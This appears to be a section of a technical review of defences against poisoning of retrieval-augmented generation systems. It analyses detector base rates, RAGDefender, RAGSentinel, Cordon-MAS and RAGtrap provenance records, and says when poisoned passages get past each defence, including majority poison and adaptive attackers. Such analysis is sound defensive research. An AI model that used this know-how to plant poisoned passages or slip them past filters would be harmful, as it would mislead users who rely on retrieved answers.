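Most tests of detectors use far more poison than a real document store is likely to contain. RevPRAG and D-SCAN each used equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples. Kumar and Sahaym calibrated their detector on retrieved passages, 34% of which were poisoned.

Suppose 1 passage in 1,000 is poisoned, and a detector catches 95% of the poison with a 5% false-positive rate. In a store of 100,000 passages, 100 are poisoned and 99,900 are clean. The detector flags 95 poisoned passages and 4,995 clean ones, so only 95 of its 5,090 flags, or about 2%, are correct. In general:

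share of flags that are correct = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

Here p is the share of passages that are poisoned, r is the share of poison the detector catches, and f is the false-positive rate. About 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct on a test set that is half poison.

| False-positive rate | Correct flags if 1 in 1,000 is poisoned | Correct flags if half are poisoned |
|---|---|---|
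| 5% | 2% | 95% |
| 1% | 9% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 49% | 99.9% |

If 1 in 1,000 answers were poisoned, about 9% of RevPRAG's flags would be correct at its headline rates of 98% detection and about 1% false positives. At the 7% false-positive rate it had on HotpotQA with one model, about 1% would be correct.

The share of poisoned passages also changes what a detector's score means. Suppose a detector calibrated on data with 34% poison gives a passage a 90% probability of being poisoned, and that this is accurate for such data. If only 1 passage in 1,000 is poisoned, the same evidence implies a probability of about 1.7%.

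An operator can correct scores for this difference, but only if the detector's estimates are sound. When Kumar and Sahaym applied such a correction, it did not change the estimated harm on medical and financial documents and increased it on legal ones. Their detector gave most passages scores close to 0 or 1, where a moderate change in the threshold has no effect. In 12 of 26 combinations of collection and attack, three different rules for setting the threshold led to the same decision on every passage, so an operator can't use such a benchmark to choose a threshold.

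A rate of 1 in 1,000 is only an average, because poisoned passages tend to cluster around the questions an attacker targets. Most questions retrieve none, but a targeted question may retrieve mostly poison. Several flagged passages for the same question are therefore stronger evidence of poisoning than one, though a detector may also flag several clean passages on an unusual subject.

The harm from false alarms depends on how the system responds to them. Dropping one clean passage out of ten usually does little harm. Sending 5,000 documents to human reviewers to find 95 poisoned ones is much more expensive. If the system refuses to answer whenever there is an alarm, a 5% false-alarm rate would turn away about 1 in 20 honest users.

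In this example, an operator who wants about half of the flags to be correct needs a false-positive rate near 0.1%. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent clean passages, even if the detector flags none of them. Kumar and Sahaym set most of their fitted thresholds on 200 or fewer clean passages.

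## Can a defence rely on more than the passage's text?

An attacker chooses every word of a poisoned passage. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, object that a defence that uses only surface features works in "exactly the space the attacker controls". A system can also compare a passage with the others retrieved for the same question, provided enough of them are unpoisoned. It can limit how far any passage influences the answer, but this assumes that some check can separate sound claims from false ones. It can also record where each passage came from, which helps only once someone has identified the bad source.

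### Agreement among the retrieved passages

Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, present RAGDefender, which treats close similarity between passages as a sign of poison. For questions that need a single fact, it works in three steps:

1. It splits the retrieved passages into two groups by the similarity of their vectors.
2. It finds the five most characteristic words in the set. If more than half of the passages contain most of these words, it assumes that the larger group is poisoned, and otherwise the smaller. The size of that group is n, its estimate of the number of poisoned passages.
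3. It takes the n(n − 1)/2 most similar pairs and removes the n passages that figure most strongly in them.

Suppose the system retrieves five passages about the Varnholt Clock Museum, and three of them are poisoned and give 1874 in similar words. If n is 3, the method looks at the three closest pairs. These pairs probably consist of the poisoned passages, so the method removes all three passages.

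RAGDefender can work when poisoned passages outnumber clean ones because it looks for a tight group of any size. With four poisoned passages for each clean one on NQ, it cut the attack success rate against Gemini from 89% to 2%. Kim and colleagues also tested an attack that made the poisoned passages less alike. With two poisoned passages for each clean one, that attack succeeded on 15% of MS-MARCO questions, compared with 97% without the defence. Results were worse in one RAG design, BlendedRAG, where the average success rate with six poisoned passages for each clean one fell only from 90% to 62%. All these tests assumed that the system retrieved at least one clean passage, so they don't cover attacks that fill the whole context with poisoned passages.

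A single poisoned passage is harder for RAGDefender to handle. When it has only one passage to remove, it finds the closest pair and removes one of the two. If one poisoned passage gives 1874 and several clean ones give 1911, the closest pair may well be two clean passages, and the method would then remove one of those. Confundo, ToxicRAG and CorruptRAG all need only one poisoned document per question, but the main tests of RAGDefender used at least as many poisoned passages as clean ones.

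RAGSentinel uses similarity the other way round and trusts the majority. An encoder that is separate from the answering model processes the question alone, and then the question with each passage. The change in the encoder's internal numbers gives one vector per passage. All the passages share a subject, so RAGSentinel subtracts the average vector and keeps what is particular to each, z_i. It then finds the geometric median of these vectors, the point c with the smallest total distance to them:

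c = argmin_x Σ ‖x − z_i‖

RAGSentinel scores each passage by how far its direction differs from that of c and from those of its nearest neighbours. It then drops the passages that differ most and keeps at most half of the retrieved set.

Quan and colleagues prove that the remaining context contains no poison if three main conditions hold with enough margin: fewer than half of the passages are poisoned, the clean ones have similar vectors, and every poisoned vector is far enough from every clean one. An operator can't check these conditions for a real question without already knowing which passages are poisoned, so the proof doesn't certify any particular answer.

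They argue that the vectors show a passage's position on the facts, which rewording can't hide. One of their examples suggests the vectors also reflect other things. For a question about which network broadcast a television episode, the passage closest to the consensus described an educational video about teenage love.

The test results are encouraging. With the filter in place and one poisoned passage among ten, attacks succeeded on 3–11% of questions across three datasets, three small language models and three kinds of attack. Readable text produced by adversarial decoding, one of the three attacks, succeeded on 29–65% of questions without the filter and 4–9% with it. However, the filter sometimes removed useful text. With Llama-3.1-8B and no attack, it lowered accuracy from 86% to 72% on MS-MARCO and from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA.

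Quan and colleagues also simulated attackers who knew the method and chose the passage most likely to get past it from 50 candidates. Their success rate never exceeded 11%. The attackers judged candidates with the defence's default encoder, which makes the test more demanding, but choosing among 50 finished texts is a much weaker search than optimising the text itself.

#### When poison outnumbers clean evidence

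Trusting the majority can fail when most of the passages are false. Suppose ten passages each give an opening year for the museum, and place the true year, 1911, at 0 on a line and the false year, 1874, at 1. With six true passages and four false ones, the total distance to all ten is 4 from point 0 and 6 from point 1, so the median is at 0 and the filter keeps true passages. With four true and six false, the totals swap and the median moves to 1. The filter then treats the true passages as outliers, and the five passages it keeps all give 1874.

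RAGSentinel weakens well before poison reaches a majority. The table gives averages over three datasets, with ten passages retrieved.

| Poisoned passages | ASR | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 68% |
| 2 | 12% | 61% |
| 3 | 22% | 53% |
| 4 | 36% | 44% |

Real clean passages also agree less than those in the example. If six clean passages variously describe the café, the architect and the opening hours, four poisoned passages that all give 1874 may be the largest group in agreement.

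RAGDefender doesn't depend on a clean majority, but it can mistake true passages for poisoned ones. If eight newspapers reprint the museum's own press release, the true passages form the kind of tight group that RAGDefender treats as suspect. Similarity alone doesn't show whether passages copy one source or come from one attacker.

### Limits on what a passage can influence

Yu and colleagues observed that a model can identify a contradiction and still repeat the false claim. On questions from SciFact and NQ, they told DeepSeek-Chat to check the retrieved documents for contradictions and ignore suspicious information. The attack success rate fell only from 34% to 24%, although the model had identified the contradictions in its written reasoning. The paper also reports "I don't know" for 82% of these questions. This figure and the attack success rate add up to more than 100%, so some answers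 must count as both "I don't know" and a successful attack.

Their defence, Cordon-MAS, keeps the retrieved text away from the model that writes the answer. It divides the work among four components, each of which runs on a language model:

1. The Extractor reads the documents and writes each relevant claim on a card with a subject, a relation, an object and a source.
2. The Auditor compares the cards and rejects risky claims.
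3. The Gate decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question.
4. The Synthesizer writes the answer from the approved claims alone.

A long passage about a supposed discovery in the town archive would become "museum, opened in, 1874". The card drops the persuasive story, and an instruction hidden in the passage should not reach the Synthesizer. The false date survives, so the system still needs a way to reject it. The Auditor calculates a risk score:

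R = I × (1 − S)

The variable I measures how much the answer changes when the claim is removed. S is the share of claims about the same subject in other documents that agree with it. The Auditor rejects a claim if R is above 0.65. The table applies the formula to the museum, with I set to 0.9 throughout.

| Documents giving 1911 / 1874 | R for 1911 | R for 1874 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 1 | 0.30 | 0.90 | accepts 1911 |
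| 1 / 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | rejects both |
| 1 / 5 | 0.90 | 0.18 | accepts 1874 |

The Auditor therefore also relies on agreement, and several poisoned documents can turn the score against the truth.

#### The test against Confundo

Yu and colleagues tested Cordon-MAS on the Confundo-style poison described earlier, but they don't make clear where the poison came from or how much they used. They state one poisoned document per question, while their count of documents at each stage lists 238 for 50 SciFact questions, or nearly five each.

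The table compares Cordon-MAS with RobustRAG and with an undefended system. RobustRAG has the model answer from separate groups of passages and then combines the answers. The last column gives the share of questions that Cordon-MAS answered when no passages were poisoned.

| Dataset | ASR, no defence | ASR, RobustRAG | ASR, Cordon-MAS | Clean questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 62.0% | 44.0% | 2.0% | 74% |
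| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 6.1% | 0% | 40% |
| MS-MARCO | 20.9% | 9.3% | 4.7% | 79% |
| FiQA | 18.0% | 10.0% | 4.0% | 58% |
| NQ | 8.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 50% |
| Average | 27.5% | 14.3% | 2.1% | 60% |

The attack did not reach its published strength even without a defence, so the test shows only that Cordon-MAS can block most attacks by a weaker version. The test also leaves out the versions of Confundo that slant opinions or cause hallucinations.

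The defence did much worse in a larger test on SciFact. On 98 questions, the attack succeeded 65.3% of the time without a defence and 46.9% with the same Auditor as before. An improved Auditor, which also uses the model's own knowledge to judge whether a claim is plausible, lowered the rate to 26.5%. Yu and colleagues consider the larger test more reliable. They attribute the gap between the two tests mainly to the questions sampled, which brought in more poisoned documents that agreed with one another. The difference between one success in 50 and 46 in 98 is too large to be ordinary sampling error, so the tests probably differed in how much poison each question received.

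With five poisoned documents per SciFact question, the CorruptRAG attack also succeeded less often against the improved Auditor (26% of questions) than against the original (60%) or no defence (62%). The improvement depends on the model's existing knowledge of the subject, so it would not help with a question about an obscure museum.

#### The loss in correct answers

Cordon-MAS declines to answer when it has too few approved claims. Yu and colleagues estimate that, without an attack, it answers about 49% of all questions correctly, compared with 53% for the undefended system. This small average loss hides large differences. For the three datasets with the necessary figures, multiplying the share of questions answered by the share of those answers that were correct gives:

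| Dataset | Correct, no defence | Correct, Cordon-MAS |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 46% | 64% |
| MS-MARCO | 67% | 64% |
| NQ | 66% | 39% |

On NQ, the defence stopped an attack that had succeeded on 8% of questions, but it lost 27 correct answers per 100 questions when there was no attack. Yu and colleagues argue that a refusal is safer than a wrong answer given without warning, which is a good argument for medical advice but a weaker one for museum opening dates.

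Their comparison of components also suggests that keeping text from the final model is not enough. When they removed the Auditor but kept the other three components, the average attack success rate rose from 6% to 41%, higher than the 27.5% they measured with no defence. The Auditor's check on claims, a kind of detection, apparently provides most of the protection. This weakens their conclusion that poisoning is a problem of information flow rather than detection.

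### Records of where a passage came from

In *RAGtrap*, Kapelinski and Kreutz built a prototype that records the provenance, or origin, of every chunk at ingestion. Each record contains the chunk's web address, an identity for its supplier, a SHA-256 hash of the text, the time, and any detector verdicts. The operator signs the record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

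A valid signature shows that nobody without the private key has altered the record. Recomputing the hash shows that the chunk's text hasn't changed since the operator admitted it. Neither check shows that the text is true, and the signature would be valid whether the chunk gave the date as 1874 or 1911. The record doesn't prove authorship either, because the operator signs it, not the source. If someone broke into the museum's website and changed the date, the record would still correctly name the website as the source.

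Records of each chunk's source become useful after somebody finds a bad passage. Suppose a visitor reports a wrong opening year, and the operator finds the chunk behind it. One index maps the chunk's hash to its source, and a second lists the other chunks from that source. The operator can then delete them all and refuse new ones from the same source.

Kapelinski and Kreutz tested removal on 206 documents, each with three poisoned passages inserted. Deleting every affected document removed 1,290 chunks, of which 672 were clean. Deleting by source removed the 618 chunks recorded under the attacker's identity and no clean ones, largely because the researchers had given all the poisoned passages one identity and the clean text another. With real sources, deleting everything recorded under a whole wiki would also remove the work of its honest contributors, and an attacker whose passages are recorded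 under a single user account can open another.

The lookup also needs an exact copy of the stored text. It traced 99% of 500 poisoned passages to their source, and missed five because the store held identical text under another source. When the researchers reworded about half of the passages first, to imitate text recovered from an answer log, it traced 50%. An operator can avoid this loss by logging which chunks the system used for each answer.

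### Costs, and the place of a detector

The researchers measured these costs on different machines, so the times give only a rough comparison.

| Defence | Added work | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| RAGDefender | comparing vectors and words, without a graphics processor | 0.77 seconds per question |
| RAGSentinel | 11 runs of the encoder for ten passages | 0.85–1.16 seconds per question in total, up from about 0.5 |
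| Cordon-MAS | 3–4 language-model calls per question | 2.2 times the response time and 2.8 times the cost |
| RAGtrap | one signature per chunk at ingestion | 56 microseconds and 575 bytes per chunk |

RAGDefender and RAGSentinel are themselves detectors, and either could replace a perplexity filter. RAGDefender suits attacks that use many similar passages, while RAGSentinel suits attacks that use one or two. An operator can't simply run both and remove whatever either one flags, because RAGDefender treats a tight group of passages as suspicious and RAGSentinel treats it as trustworthy.

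Cordon-MAS complements a detector that works on whole passages. It can reduce the effect of persuasive wording and hidden instructions that the detector misses, but it still has to recognise false claims.

RAGtrap can't replace a detector, because it does nothing until a person or another program has identified a suspect chunk or source. Kapelinski and Kreutz tested two published tracing methods that could identify these from the text and the model's responses. RAGForensics found 96% of the poisoned passages and wrongly flagged 13% of the clean ones, taking 1.7 seconds per passage. RAGOrigin found nearly all of the poisoned passages and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones, taking 0.06 seconds per passage. These results are for poisoned passages released with *PoisonedRAG*, so they don't show how well either method would find passages from CPA-RAG or Confundo.
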